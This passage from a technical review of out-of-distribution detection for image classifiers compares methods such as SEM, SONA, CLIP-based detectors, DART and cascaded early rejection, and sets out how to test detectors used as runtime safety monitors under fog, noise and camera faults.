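On the near-OOD digits benchmark, where 78% of the in-distribution test images are altered, SEM leads MSP by 52 points. When the new classes come from notMNIST, a set of letters in a similar style, MSP has an AUROC of 88.8% on clean digits and 32.5% on clean and altered digits together. This implies an AUROC of about 17% on the altered digits alone. The same calculation gives 96% for SEM.

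The subtraction accounts for less of this improvement than the formula suggests. Yang, Zhou and Liu also scored the digits with $\log p(x)$ alone and reached 87.3% on near-OOD and 60.8% on far-OOD. Subtracting $\log p(x_n)$ adds only 1.2 points on near-OOD and 8.9 on far-OOD. Most of the near-OOD advantage over MSP comes from modelling the density of the final features. Fine-tuning also contributes, and most of its near-OOD benefit comes from ordinary classification training, even without the special loss for style.

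SEM's drawback appears when all the known-class images are clean. With clean MNIST digits as the known images and texture photographs as the new ones, MSP has an AUROC of 99.3% and SEM only 77.3%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of digits, MSP also accepts 2.4% of the textures, while SEM accepts 90.7%. In the X-ray benchmark, the new images include CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, which a hospital would reasonably expect a detector to reject. SEM separates these from chest X-rays with an AUROC of only 52.5%, compared with 77.1% for the Mahalanobis score.

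When Yang, Zhou and Liu used $p(x_n)$ alone as the score in the clean digits test, its AUROC was between 99.8% and 100% on all six new-class sets. First-layer statistics are therefore enough to solve that test without recognising any digits. SEM subtracts this information, so the loss is partly intended, but the independence assumption makes it larger than necessary. If the final layers have already discarded some of an image's style, subtracting $\log p(x_n)$ removes a larger style penalty than $\log p(x)$ contains, and an image in a very strange style scores too high. Multiplying $\log p(x_n)$ by a weight below one, chosen on validation images, might keep part of the benefit and avoid the worst failures.

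MOS organises ImageNet's classes into a two-level hierarchy, which it uses for both classification and detection. Zhang and colleagues found that it had the smallest drop of any method when they added shifted images, from 72.85% to 66.17% on near-OOD. The pooled formula gives MOS about 60.2% on shifted images alone, compared with 47.1% for MSP and 53.5% for GradNorm, so its small drop doesn't just reflect a low starting score. However, MOS trails MSP by 3.2 points on clean near-OOD images and 2.5 points on clean far-OOD ones, and its classifier is 3.4 points less accurate.

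### Training against outliers that look familiar

Detectors can also learn from examples of what to reject. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every known class equal probability when the image belongs to some other class. If these outliers also differ from images of the known classes in background and style, the classifier can reject them by appearance and learns little about objects.

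*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduces SONA, which turns training images into outliers that keep much of their original look, to try to remove this shortcut. SONA uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. It adds a random amount of noise to a training image, for example of a barn, then removes the noise while steering the model away from "barn" and towards another label, such as "airliner".

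The steering depends on the difference between the noise the model predicts with and without a label. For the original label $a$, this difference is

$$\psi_a = \epsilon(z_t, a) - \epsilon(z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy image in the model's compressed representation. Where $\psi_a$ is large, the label matters a great deal, so SONA treats that region as the object and marks it with a mask $S_a$. Where $\psi_a$ is smallest, the label hardly matters, and a second mask $N_a$ marks the region as "nuisance", such as the sky or grass. With $b$ as the new label, the steering term at each step is

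$$\Delta = -S_a\psi_a + N_a\psi_a + S_b(1-N_a)\psi_b$$

The first term removes the barn, the second preserves the surroundings, and the third adds the airliner wherever it doesn't overlap with those surroundings. The amount of initial noise controls how much of the original image remains, so the outliers range from close copies of the scene to fairly loose ones.

The classifier then trains on both the original images and the outliers:

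$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{outlier}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$$

The first loss trains the network to classify images as usual, and the second pushes its predictions for outliers towards equal probabilities for all classes. The third reduces the mutual information between the features of an outlier and those of its source image, so that knowing one reveals little about the other. Because the two images share much of their background, the network has to rely on the object to tell them apart. At test time, the detector uses the ordinary energy score.

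Yoon and colleagues report that SONA reaches a near-OOD AUROC of 88.5% with 200 ImageNet classes as the known classes, about six points above the baseline methods. The best near-OOD result that Zhang and colleagues obtained on their benchmark with the same 200 classes was 84.8%, from outlier exposure with real photographs of ImageNet's other 800 classes. These results are only loosely comparable, because training details can differ and SONA benefits from everything the diffusion model has learned. If some of the labels used to generate outliers resemble the test classes, part of the gain may also come from training on similar objects.

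The 88.5% measures how well the detector finds new classes, but a detector should also accept known objects whose appearance has changed. SONA's outliers teach the classifier that familiar surroundings don't guarantee a familiar object. They don't include known objects with an unfamiliar appearance, so nothing in this training directly discourages the detector from flagging a foggy barn. AugMix provides those examples and can be combined with SONA. A full-spectrum test of classifiers trained with AugMix alone, SONA alone and both would show whether their benefits add up. SONA also takes more work than AugMix, because a diffusion model has to generate the outliers before the classifier can train on them.

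### Large-scale pretraining

Another approach is to start from a model already trained on widely varied images, instead of creating the variety artificially. Zhang and colleagues compared three vision transformers of the same size. The first was trained on ImageNet-1K with labels. The second, CLIP, classified images by comparing them with written class names and had no further training on ImageNet. The third, DINOv2, had learned from a large image collection without labels and needed only a linear classifier on top.

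DINOv2 did better than the ordinary model on both near-OOD and far-OOD, with and without shifted images. CLIP was clearly better on far-OOD in both settings, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about CLIP because most detectors didn't work with it at the time.

Some of the improvement may come from such models' training data. Large web collections contain many drawings, paintings and toys, so a cartoon dog that is a shifted image for an ImageNet classifier may be familiar to CLIP from training. This fits Averly and Chao's finding that MSP accepts far more ImageNet-R renditions with a CLIP network than with an ordinary ResNet-50. Severe fog or noise is probably much rarer on the web, so a model that tolerates changes in style may not tolerate corruptions.

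Later evidence on corruptions appears to conflict. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, report that CLIP-style detectors are resilient to common image noise but highly sensitive to the wording of the text prompts. The detectors they studied compare an image with $K$ prompts for known classes, such as "a photo of a dog", and $M$ prompts for everything else, such as "an unrelated object". If $s_i$ is the similarity between the image and prompt $i$, and $k$ is the best-matching known class, a typical score is

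$$S(x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K+M} e^{s_i}}$$

If noise lowers the similarity to every prompt by the same amount, this score stays the same, which is one possible source of resilience.

In the DART paper, Lee and colleagues also tested four CLIP-based detectors in the ImageNet setup described earlier, where images of both known and new classes are corrupted at severity 5. The simplest, MCM, uses a softmax score like the one above, but with prompts for the known classes only.

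| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, clean | FPR95, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 96.39 | 81.43 | 14.40 | 63.08 |
| GL-MCM | 93.75 | 82.85 | 22.28 | 57.45 |
| LoCoOp | 97.14 | 84.18 | 10.73 | 58.02 |
| AdaNeg | 95.64 | 77.14 | 10.54 | 66.56 |

MCM accepts about one in seven new-class images when they are clean and nearly two in three when they are corrupted. This increase makes it hard to call MCM resilient, but several differences between the papers could explain the disagreement.

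Severity is the most obvious difference, since a claim about common image noise may hold at levels milder than severity 5. Lee, Cao and colleagues also compare changes to images with changes to text, so "resilient" partly means that noise did less harm than rewording the prompts. MCM's results don't include that comparison.

The AUROC a detector loses under corruption also depends on where it starts. By the bell-curve conversion used earlier, the gap between known and new classes shrinks from 2.5 to 1.3 standard deviations for MCM on CLIP, and from 1.6 to 0.9 for MSP on RegNetY-16GF under the same corruptions and with the same new-class sets. Both detectors lose about half of their separation, but MCM starts with more and still has the higher AUROC on corrupted images (81.4% against 72.8%). Under a milder corruption that removed a fifth of each gap, MCM would lose about 4 AUROC points and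 MSP about 5. CLIP could therefore look more resilient in such a test simply because its AUROC starts near the maximum.

The jump in FPR95 reflects the same loss of separation as the fall in AUROC, but it looks worse because FPR95 is measured at a strict threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption, AUROCs of 96.4% and 81.4% correspond to FPR95 values of about 18% and 65%, close to the 14% and 63% that the DART paper reports. FPR95 is also calculated at a threshold that accepts 95% of the corrupted known-class images. If corruption lowered all the scores, a system with a threshold set on clean images would accept fewer new objects than these FPR95 values imply, but it would also flag more known ones.

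Testing the same CLIP detectors at all five corruption severities would settle much of the disagreement. One run should corrupt only the known classes and another both known and unknown classes, and both should report false alarms at a threshold set on clean images. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* takes a step in this direction with ImageNet-FS-X, a full-spectrum test for such detectors. It finds that recent CLIP-based methods struggle to varying degrees and that none is consistently best.

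Pretraining also has drawbacks. Rephrasing a prompt can change which images pass, a problem ordinary classifiers don't have. Lee, Cao and colleagues also found that texture photographs lie close to ImageNet images in CLIP's feature space, and that detectors separate the two poorly. Textures are usually among the easier new-class sets for ordinary classifiers, partly because they look so different from ImageNet images. A model that gives less weight to low-level appearance may lose this advantage, as SEM does, although CLIP's difficulty with textures could have other causes.

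### Adapting the detector during use

A fixed detector compares a foggy image with what it learned from clear ones. DART instead estimates, while in use, where known and new classes currently lie in the network's feature space. It leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and needs no labels or access to the training data.

DART keeps two prototypes in each of several layers. One is an estimate of the average feature vector of known-class images, $p_I$, and the other of new-class images, $p_O$. For an image with features $z$, its relative distance score is

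$$\text{RDS}(x) = 1 - \frac{\lVert z - p_I\rVert}{\lVert z - p_I\rVert + \lVert z - p_O\rVert}$$

An image at a distance of 6 from the known prototype and 9 from the new one scores 1 − 6/(6 + 9) = 0.6. If fog moves all images and both prototypes by the same vector in feature space, the distances and the score stay the same. The score from a Mahalanobis or KNN detector can change, however, because its stored training features don't move.

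The prototypes have to come from unlabelled images, which DART handles in batches:

1. For the first batch, it computes MSP and splits the images into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The average features of the two groups become the first prototypes.
2. For each later batch, it computes the relative distance scores from the existing prototypes and splits the images again.
3. It discards images unusually far from their assigned prototype and averages the features of the rest in each group.
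4. It updates each prototype with a moving average, by default 80% of the old prototype plus 20% of the new average.
5. Every tenth batch, it checks whether the two prototypes have changed places.

An image's final score is the average of its relative distance scores over the selected layers. Averaging is useful because different corruptions harm different layers.

To split the scores, DART uses Otsu's method, which tries every threshold $\tau$ and picks the one that minimises the variance within the two groups:

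$$\sigma^2_{\text{within}}(\tau) = \omega_0\sigma_0^2 + \omega_1\sigma_1^2$$

Here $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of images in each group, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the variances of their scores. For scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, a split in the middle gives a within-group variance of 0.0025, while a split after the first score gives 0.035, so Otsu's method selects the middle split. But it always produces two groups, even if every image in the batch belongs to a known class.

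The check in the fifth step, called flip correction, fixes reversed prototypes. If the first split puts most known-class images in the wrong group, the prototypes will be reversed, and later batches would otherwise keep them that way. DART computes a reference point from the images that currently have a high MSP. It swaps the prototypes if the "known" one is more than twice as far from this reference as the "new" one and points in a less similar direction. On corrupted CIFAR-100, flip correction raised the average AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7%.

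#### Why two averages can be enough

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the line between the two averages should separate the groups. Let $d = \mu_{\text{known}} - \mu_{\text{new}}$ be the difference between the true averages. Projected onto $d$, the averages lie $\lVert d\rVert^2$ apart, so a threshold halfway between them is $\lVert d\rVert^2/2$ from each. If the variance of each group along $d$ is at most $\kappa\lVert d\rVert^2$, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of either group on the wrong side:

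$$P(\text{wrong side}) \le \frac{\kappa\lVert d\rVert^2}{(\lVert d\rVert^2/2)^2} = \frac{4\kappa}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ and $\lVert d\rVert = 10$, for example, at most 4% of each group is misplaced. A feature vector has many components, so moderate differences in each add up to a large $\lVert d\rVert$. The bound applies to the true averages, but DART has only estimates. In one test on small images, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions was lower at the start and above 0.9 in later batches.

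#### Results

On corrupted ImageNet with RegNetY-16GF, DART reached an average AUROC of 89.05% and an FPR95 of 19.2%, compared with 80.0% and 59.3% for ODIN, the best existing detector. DART also led on clean images, with an AUROC of 96.1%. On CLIP's features, DART scored 96.3% under corruption, while MCM scored 81.4%. CLIP's features therefore retain most of the information that separates known from new classes under corruption, but MCM's score does not use it.

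DART does not outperform other detectors in every setting. On corrupted CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 77.7%, compared with 83.6% for OODD, an adaptive method that stores training features. Adaptation can also make detection worse when images are not corrupted. On clean images with Swin-T, DART separated CIFAR-100 from scene photographs with an AUROC of 64.1%, while plain MSP reached 79.2%.

DART's average scores also don't show how it fails. For corrupted iNaturalist images, the average AUROC is 93.2% and the average FPR95 is 7.6%. Such figures would result if about 7% of batches were ranked almost completely in reverse and the rest almost perfectly. Flip correction runs only every tenth batch, so an early reversal could last for some time. Anyone relying on the detector during that time would get nearly the opposite of the right answer, which is a more serious failure than a slightly lower AUROC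 suggests.

#### Dependence on the mix of images

In the main tests, new classes make up half of every batch, far more than most systems would encounter. Lee and colleagues varied this share using a ResNet-50 and iNaturalist. They also tried a more stable version that starts with five balanced batches and then updates its prototypes more slowly.

| Known-class share of each batch | AUROC, standard | AUROC, balanced start |
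|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.7 | – |
| 50% | 96.5 | – |
| 80% | 93.9 | – |
| 90% | 70.3 | 96.2 |
| 95% | – | 95.3 |
| 99% | – | 89.2 |

The standard version performs much worse when only one image in ten is new. Starting with a balanced stream, with equal numbers of known and new objects, recovers most of the lost performance, but such a stream is hard to assemble without knowing which objects are which. If designers already have a collection of relevant new objects, they could also use it to train a detector directly.

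DART's other main assumption is that the new objects in one place resemble each other, so a single prototype can represent them. A car's camera, for example, may record an unfamiliar vehicle but is unlikely to record a medical scan. When Lee and colleagues mixed new images from two sources, the AUROC stayed between 91% and 95%, but it fell to 68.1% when they mixed all five. The average of such different images may lie close to the known classes, in which case distance from it would do little to separate new images from known ones.

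Single images are also a problem because one image can't form two groups. Lee and colleagues therefore started with a small balanced buffer and then updated the nearer prototype after each image. With Places as the new classes, the AUROC was 51.8% with a buffer of 10 images, 76.1% with a buffer of 200, and 96.3% with full batches. Part of this gap arises because the single-image test needs scores to be comparable across the whole stream, whereas the standard test computes AUROC within each batch and so ignores any drift between batches.

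DART also needs known and new classes to be similarly corrupted. When known classes had severity 5 and new ones severity 1, its ranking of the two groups was almost completely reversed. Mixed corruptions are less of a problem if both groups share them, although DART's lead can then shrink. When each batch contained all 15 corruptions, its AUROC was 92.7%, barely above ODIN's 92.2%.

In exchange, DART needs little computation or memory. For a batch of 200 images on a ResNet-50, it adds about 0.02% to the computation of one pass through the network and stores 0.04 megabytes. KNN stores more than ten gigabytes of training features, and ODIN adds three times the computation of an ordinary pass.

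A harder case for DART is a stream with no new classes, in which half of the images are clear and half are foggy. Otsu's method would still divide each batch by MSP score, and many foggy images would probably fall in the lower group. The prototypes could then come to represent the difference between foggy and clear images, which would make the detector more sensitive to appearance than a fixed one. Running DART on such a stream and then introducing a few new objects would show whether it recovers.

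## How should such a detector be tested and used as a safety monitor?

A safety monitor acts on a detector's flags, for example by stopping the system. Developers normally set the threshold for flagging an image using clean images, so fog or a failing camera can change how often the monitor raises an alarm.

### Alarm rates under a fixed threshold

Suppose the scores of known-class images follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in clear weather. A threshold of −1.645 flags 5% of them. If fog lowers every score by $\delta$, the share flagged becomes

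$$a(\delta) = \Phi(\delta - 1.645)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. For a stricter target of 1%, the constant is 2.326 instead of 1.645.

| Fall in scores (standard deviations) | Flagged, 5% threshold | Flagged, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |

A fall of one standard deviation is realistic, since corrupted ImageNet-C images score about 1.0 standard deviations below clean ones for MSP and 1.3 for ViM, according to the earlier bell-curve estimate. The 1% threshold produces fewer alarms than the 5% threshold in every row, but when scores fall by one standard deviation, its alarm rate rises ninefold, compared with fivefold for the 5% threshold.

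The alarm rate matters so much because new objects are usually rare. If a share $\pi$ of frames contains a new object, the monitor catches a share $c$ of those and flags a share $a$ of the others, then the precision, or share of alarms that are genuine, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)a}$$

A monitor might check 10,000 frames, 10 of which contain a new object, and catch 8 of those 10. If it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 ordinary frames in clear weather, 1.6% of its alarms are genuine. If fog lowers the scores by one standard deviation, it flags about 2,600 frames, and only 0.3% of its alarms are genuine even if it still catches 8 new objects.

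Requiring three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm would remove many isolated false alarms, but it would make the monitor more sensitive to weather. If frames were independent, the chance of flagging three ordinary frames in a row would rise from 0.0125% in clear weather to about 1.75% in fog, a 140-fold increase. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other, so both figures would be higher in practice.

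### Ignored alarms and missed objects

In the foggy example, an operator has to check about 325 alarms to find one new object. Operators who see that many false alarms are likely to start dismissing all alarms, including genuine ones.

Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms in fog but can cause the monitor to miss new objects. If the scores of new and known objects have the same spread and the monitor catches 80% of new objects in clear weather, their average score is about 2.5 standard deviations below that of known objects. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation brings the false alarm rate in fog back to 5%. If fog lowers the scores of new and known objects equally, the monitor still catches 80% of the new ones. But if nobody restores the old threshold when the fog clears, it catches only 44%.

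Loosening the threshold helps even less if corruption reverses the ranking, as it did for ViM in Lee and colleagues' tests, because the monitor then tends to flag a larger share of known objects than of new ones.

### A test procedure in five steps

#### 1. State what the monitor must flag

The dispute over whether a foggy image of a known object should be flagged has no general answer, so designers have to settle it for their own system before testing. To help with this, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) usefully distinguish three kinds of monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They demonstrate them on a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

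| Monitor | Flags |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Conditions in which the system is not meant to work |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Inputs within those conditions that differ from the training data |
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | Inputs that the model is likely to get wrong |

Which category an image of a foggy runway falls into depends on the system's specification. If the specification excludes landing in fog, the image is an ODD violation, even if the network finds the runway correctly. If the specification allows fog but the training set contains none, the image is OOD, and the alarm also reveals a gap in the training data. If the training set includes fog but the network still fails, the image is outside the model's scope.

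Aviation guidance already uses some of these concepts. Dario and colleagues report that the European aviation safety agency, EASA, defines the ODD as the conditions under which a machine-learning component is designed to function as intended, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. They cite EASA among the authorities that stress the need for OOD monitoring, and say authorities recommend collecting training data that represents a domain specified in advance. They describe safety standards for machine learning as still evolving.

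Defining a system's operating conditions doesn't determine which images to reject, because, as Dario and colleagues note, limits set for the whole system don't always match limits in the image data. A rule might require visibility of at least 800 metres, but an image-based monitor measures something like contrast, which also depends on the time of day and the colour of the ground. A visibility sensor could enforce the 800-metre rule directly and leave the detector to handle the other conditions.

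The division of labour between monitors also affects how to interpret a test. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a perception monitor on the assumption that another monitor detects when the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD). This is a reasonable way to design a system, but the results hold only if the other monitor works.

A complete specification also needs numbers. For example, it might require the monitor to flag at least 80% of new objects when visibility exceeds 800 metres, and no more than 2% of correctly classified objects in light fog.

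#### 2. Sweep corruption type and severity at the deployed threshold

The next step is to fix the threshold on clean images, as in real use, and measure the share of known-class images flagged under each corruption. ImageNet-C gives 75 such rates to compare with the rate on clean images. Resetting the threshold for every condition, as FPR95 does, would hide the increase in false alarms that the test is meant to measure.

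An average over conditions can hide a high alarm rate in one of them. If fog is present 5% of the time and raises the alarm rate from 5% to 26%, the overall rate is only 6%, although the monitor is barely usable in fog. The results should therefore include the alarm rate for each condition and an estimate of how often that condition occurs.

An alarm rate below 5% also needs investigation. Some corruptions raise scores, as blur does for many generative detectors. A monitor that rarely flags blurred known objects may also fail to flag blurred new ones.

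Testing at only one severity can be misleading because detectors do not always get steadily worse as corruption increases. Krumpl and colleagues added Gaussian noise at five strengths to images from their almond-sorting task. Detection generally got worse, but at the two highest strengths KNN became better at detecting non-food objects, unrelated photographs and synthetic images. They suggest that noise may provide extra cues that distinguish these images from almonds.

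Checking a stricter target for the alarm rate takes more test images. With 1,000 clean images, a measured alarm rate of 1% means about 10 alarms, and the 95% uncertainty range runs from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. With 100,000 images, the range narrows to between 0.94% and 1.06%.

#### 3. Corrupt known and new classes together

Fog covers new objects as well as known ones, so the test also needs images of new classes with the same corruption. Each condition then has two results, the alarm rate for known classes and the catch rate for new ones. A high catch rate alone doesn't show that the monitor can tell new objects from known ones, because a monitor that flags every foggy image also catches every new object in fog.

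The table below shows the share of new-class images that each detector catches when its threshold flags 5% of known-class images in the same condition. The shares are calculated from Lee and colleagues' FPR95 values for RegNetY-16GF.

| Detector | New classes caught, clean | New classes caught, both corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 61.8% | 31.1% |
| MSP | 55.4% | 28.4% |
| ViM | 43.4% | 2.7% |
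| ODIN | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 20.8% | 2.2% |
| KNN | 15.2% | 4.4% |

On corrupted images, ViM, Mahalanobis and KNN do worse than random flagging, which would catch 5% of the new objects by flagging 5% of all images. If one frame in 1,000 contained a new object, about 0.05% of ViM's alarms would be correct, compared with 0.1% for frames picked at random.

These figures hold only if someone has reset the threshold for the corruption, so a test should also report results at the threshold fixed on clean images. If resetting the threshold restores a useful catch rate, the monitor mainly needs recalibrating for fog; otherwise it needs a different score.

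The test also needs many more new objects than a realistic stream contains. If the detector catches 8 out of 10, its true catch rate could be anywhere between about 44% and 97%. With 1,000 images of new objects, the uncertainty shrinks to about 2.5 percentage points either way. Testers can then calculate precision for the rate at which new objects actually occur.

#### 4. Compare with MSP and with a trivial detector

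A new detector should first be compared with MSP, which takes almost no computation and beat the other eight detectors in every failure-detection test by Yang and colleagues. The new detector should improve on MSP at the chosen threshold and under the expected corruptions, not only in average AUROC on clean images.

The trivial detector could measure an image's compressed file size, as suggested earlier for generative models, or its contrast or sharpness (the average difference between neighbouring pixels). It would flag images whose value falls outside the range that contains 95% of clean known-class images. The range needs both a lower and an upper limit, because blur makes files smaller and noise makes them larger.

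If the trivial detector catches nearly as many new-class images as the real one, those images can be detected from low-level appearance alone. Testers can correct this by collecting new-class images with the same camera, lighting and processing as the known-class images, then repeating the comparison.

The sanity check Yang and colleagues ran on networks with random weights is also useful here. If a trained network and an untrained one flag the same corruptions in about the same proportions, training may have contributed little to that response.

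#### 5. Report alarms on correctly classified images separately

For each condition, testers should divide known-class images into four groups by whether the classifier was right and whether the monitor raised an alarm. Combining the groups hides whether a rise in alarms reflects a rise in errors.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for evaluating a monitor. Safety gain is the benefit of adding the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the loss of useful performance. In the simplest version, errors the monitor catches count towards safety gain, errors it misses count towards residual hazard, and correct answers it flags count towards availability cost.

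To use these measures, designers must state how serious each kind of error is. Suppose 10,000 frames include 10 new objects and 500 known objects that the classifier gets wrong. The table compares two invented monitors that raise almost the same number of alarms on these frames.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| New objects caught | 8 | 5 |
| Misclassified known objects caught | 100 | 350 |
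| Correct answers flagged | 400 | 150 |
| Safety gain if every error counts as 1 | 108 | 355 |
| Safety gain if a new object counts as 100 | 900 | 850 |

Monitor B is far better if all errors are equally serious. If missing a new object is 100 times as serious as confusing two known ones, monitor A has a slightly higher safety gain, though it still flags more correct answers than monitor B. The choice between new-class detection and failure detection therefore depends partly on how serious each kind of error is, which the designer of a braking system can judge better than a benchmark can measure.

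*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* evaluates its monitor with the same three measures and makes the same point that unnecessary interventions reduce the perception system's availability. A car that brakes for every patch of mist may miss few hazards, but people would soon stop using it.

### Separate checks for image quality and new classes

An operator can't tell from a single score whether to clean the lens or look for an unfamiliar object. One solution is to split the monitor into an image-quality check and a new-class check.

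*Halt the Hallucination* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides detection in a similar way. Its method, cascaded early rejection (CER), applies a signal check near the start of the network and a class check at a later layer. The network stops processing an image that fails either check, which also saves computation.

The signal check uses a Laplacian filter, which compares each point with its neighbours. A common version multiplies the central value by four and subtracts the four values around it. In an even grey area with a brightness of 100, the response is zero everywhere. A dead pixel with a value of 0 produces a response of 400 in absolute size at its own position and 100 at each of its four neighbours. CER applies the filter to the network's early feature maps $z_1$, averages the absolute response over each map, and combines the $K$ channels with the strongest responses:

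$$S_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c \in \text{top } K} \log\left(\text{average of } |z_1^{(c)} * \text{Laplacian}|\right)$$

An image passes if this score lies in a range derived from familiar images. Using only the strongest channels keeps the average from hiding a fault that affects a few channels.

The second check compares the direction of an image's features with a stored direction for each class. Written so that higher means more familiar, its score is

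$$S_2 = \log \sum_j e^{\kappa_j \cos\theta_j}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the features and the direction for class $j$, and $\kappa_j$ adjusts for how widely that class spreads. The length of the feature vector drops out, so strong responses to noise or sharp edges can't raise the score through their size alone.

Peng and colleagues tested CER on CIFAR-100 images with three kinds of simulated damage. "Sensor failure" adds dead pixels and stripes, "environment" lowers contrast and shifts colours to imitate fog and low exposure, and "transmission" adds heavy compression and patches of noise. The table shows FPR95 with the damaged images counted as OOD. PALM is a detector that represents each class by several prototypes.

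| Damage | MSP | Energy | PALM | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | 61.78% | 40.13% | 25.60% | 3.30% |
| Environment | 81.20% | 66.76% | 8.13% | 5.82% |
| Transmission | 84.40% | 78.45% | 61.25% | 28.25% |

CER catches nearly 97% of the images with sensor damage, compared with about 60% for energy. This is a strong result for detecting a broken camera, but the test counts every damaged image as one to reject, even if the classifier would still label it correctly. By the same measure, CER rejects about 94% of the images with simulated fog or low exposure. A car with a monitor like this would lose almost all of its classifier's output in fog, even for pedestrians and vehicles that the classifier could still recognise.

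It is also unclear what the signal check detects in images of new classes. On iSUN, a set of scene photographs, CER reduced FPR95 from PALM's 41.56% to 24.63%, and the signal check alone rejected over 60% of the images. But on Places365, which also contains scenes, CER did slightly worse than PALM (70.55% against 67.80%). A filter for fine detail can't recognise a scene, so the check's success on iSUN probably comes from sharpness or traces of resizing. Peng and colleagues also found that SVHN and MNIST images have much less high-frequency energy than CIFAR-100 images. That difference helps CER on this benchmark, but a trivial sharpness detector should also do well there.

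#### Using the quality check without rejecting every poor image

The image-quality check doesn't have to block an image. Keeping its result separate from that of the new-class check allows four different responses.

| Image quality | New-class check | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Pass | Use the classifier's answer |
| Normal | Flag | Treat the object as possibly new and ask a person |
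| Poor | Pass | Use the answer cautiously, and adjust or clean the camera |
| Poor | Flag | Take another picture or switch to a fallback |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, because fog may have lowered the new-class score of a familiar object. Taking another picture with different camera settings may resolve the doubt. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that better settings can substantially improve a classifier's accuracy. The best settings for a classifier were not necessarily those that looked best to people, so automatic exposure may not choose them.

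The quality check could also select a threshold for the new-class check. For each condition $q$, such as clear weather or light fog, the designer would choose the threshold $\tau_q$ so that

$$P(S(x) < \tau_q \mid \text{known class}, q) = 0.05$$

Using separate thresholds for clear and foggy conditions keeps the alarm rate at 5% in both and avoids leaving the looser threshold in place when the fog clears. This requires known-class images from each condition, and it works only if new objects still score below known ones in fog. An adaptive detector also updates its reference points as conditions change, but it can learn the wrong distinction.

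Adding a second check increases false alarms unless the designer adjusts both thresholds. If each check flags 5% of clean images and their errors are independent, together they flag 9.75%. To keep the total near 5%, each can flag only about 2.5%, which reduces the number of new objects the monitor catches.

Using two separate checks helps little if both respond to the same changes. Peng and colleagues remove the effect of feature length from their second check, but corruption can also change the direction of the features. One could test this directly by mildly corrupting known-class images, keeping those the classifier still gets right, and measuring how many the second check accepts.

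### Evidence from real cameras and applications

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, but real changes in image quality often occur together. Raising a camera's ISO setting makes the image brighter and can add noise. A slower shutter speed also brightens it but blurs moving objects, and a wider aperture brightens it but leaves less of the scene in focus. A detector that works under brightness changes, noise and blur separately may fail when two of them occur at once.

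Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES to study such changes with a real camera. They showed 2,000 ImageNet images on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lights on or off, varying the ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The dataset contains 202,000 photographs of 200 classes. Each of the 1,000 test images appears in 54 photographs with manual settings and 10 with automatic exposure.

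Baek and colleagues used an EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, to compare the scores of the rephotographed ImageNet-ES images with those of ordinary familiar images and texture images. MSP, ViM and ODIN clearly separated the familiar images from the textures, but the ImageNet-ES scores spread across the whole range between them. Labelling all the rephotographed images as in-distribution, or all of them as OOD, would therefore cause many errors. Some had lost so much visual information that no classifier could be expected to recognise the object. Baek and colleagues prefer Averly and Chao's definition, which depends on whether the classifier gets each image right.

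This is good evidence that detector scores vary widely under real camera settings, but the setup covers only some of the effects that occur outdoors. A picture on a screen is flat and still, so a slow shutter can't blur a moving object and a wide aperture can't blur the background. The screen may also add reflections or a pixel pattern. Using the best-exposed photograph of each screen image as the clean reference, instead of the original file, would separate the effect of the camera settings from that of rephotographing a screen.

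Industrial inspection is easier to control. Krumpl and colleagues photographed a white-balance target and compared its brightness with saved reference values to detect changes in the lighting, camera settings or hardware. Because the target never changes, a deviation can't come from an unfamiliar object. A factory could use this method for routine image-quality checks, but it would not detect blur or dust that affects only a single falling item.

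The dataset's photographs contain natural flaws such as slight motion blur, uneven lighting and occasional dust. But its test images for camera faults are artificial, as is the noise in its five-level sweep. The dataset therefore provides strong evidence about how detectors respond to new objects in front of a real industrial camera, and weaker evidence about how they respond when that camera deteriorates.

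It also shows why a detector needs testing in the setting where it will be used. MCM, the CLIP-based detector, reached an AUROC of 96.4% on clean ImageNet in the tests by Lee and colleagues. On the almond task, it scored only 43.7% when the new objects were other foods. It scored 9.6% on the synthetic images, which means it rated artificial patterns as more familiar than real almonds in about nine pairs out of ten. Even after Krumpl and colleagues improved the text prompts, CLIP without further training classified only 34.7% of the almond images correctly. They argue that such close-up industrial photographs are rare or absent in public web collections.

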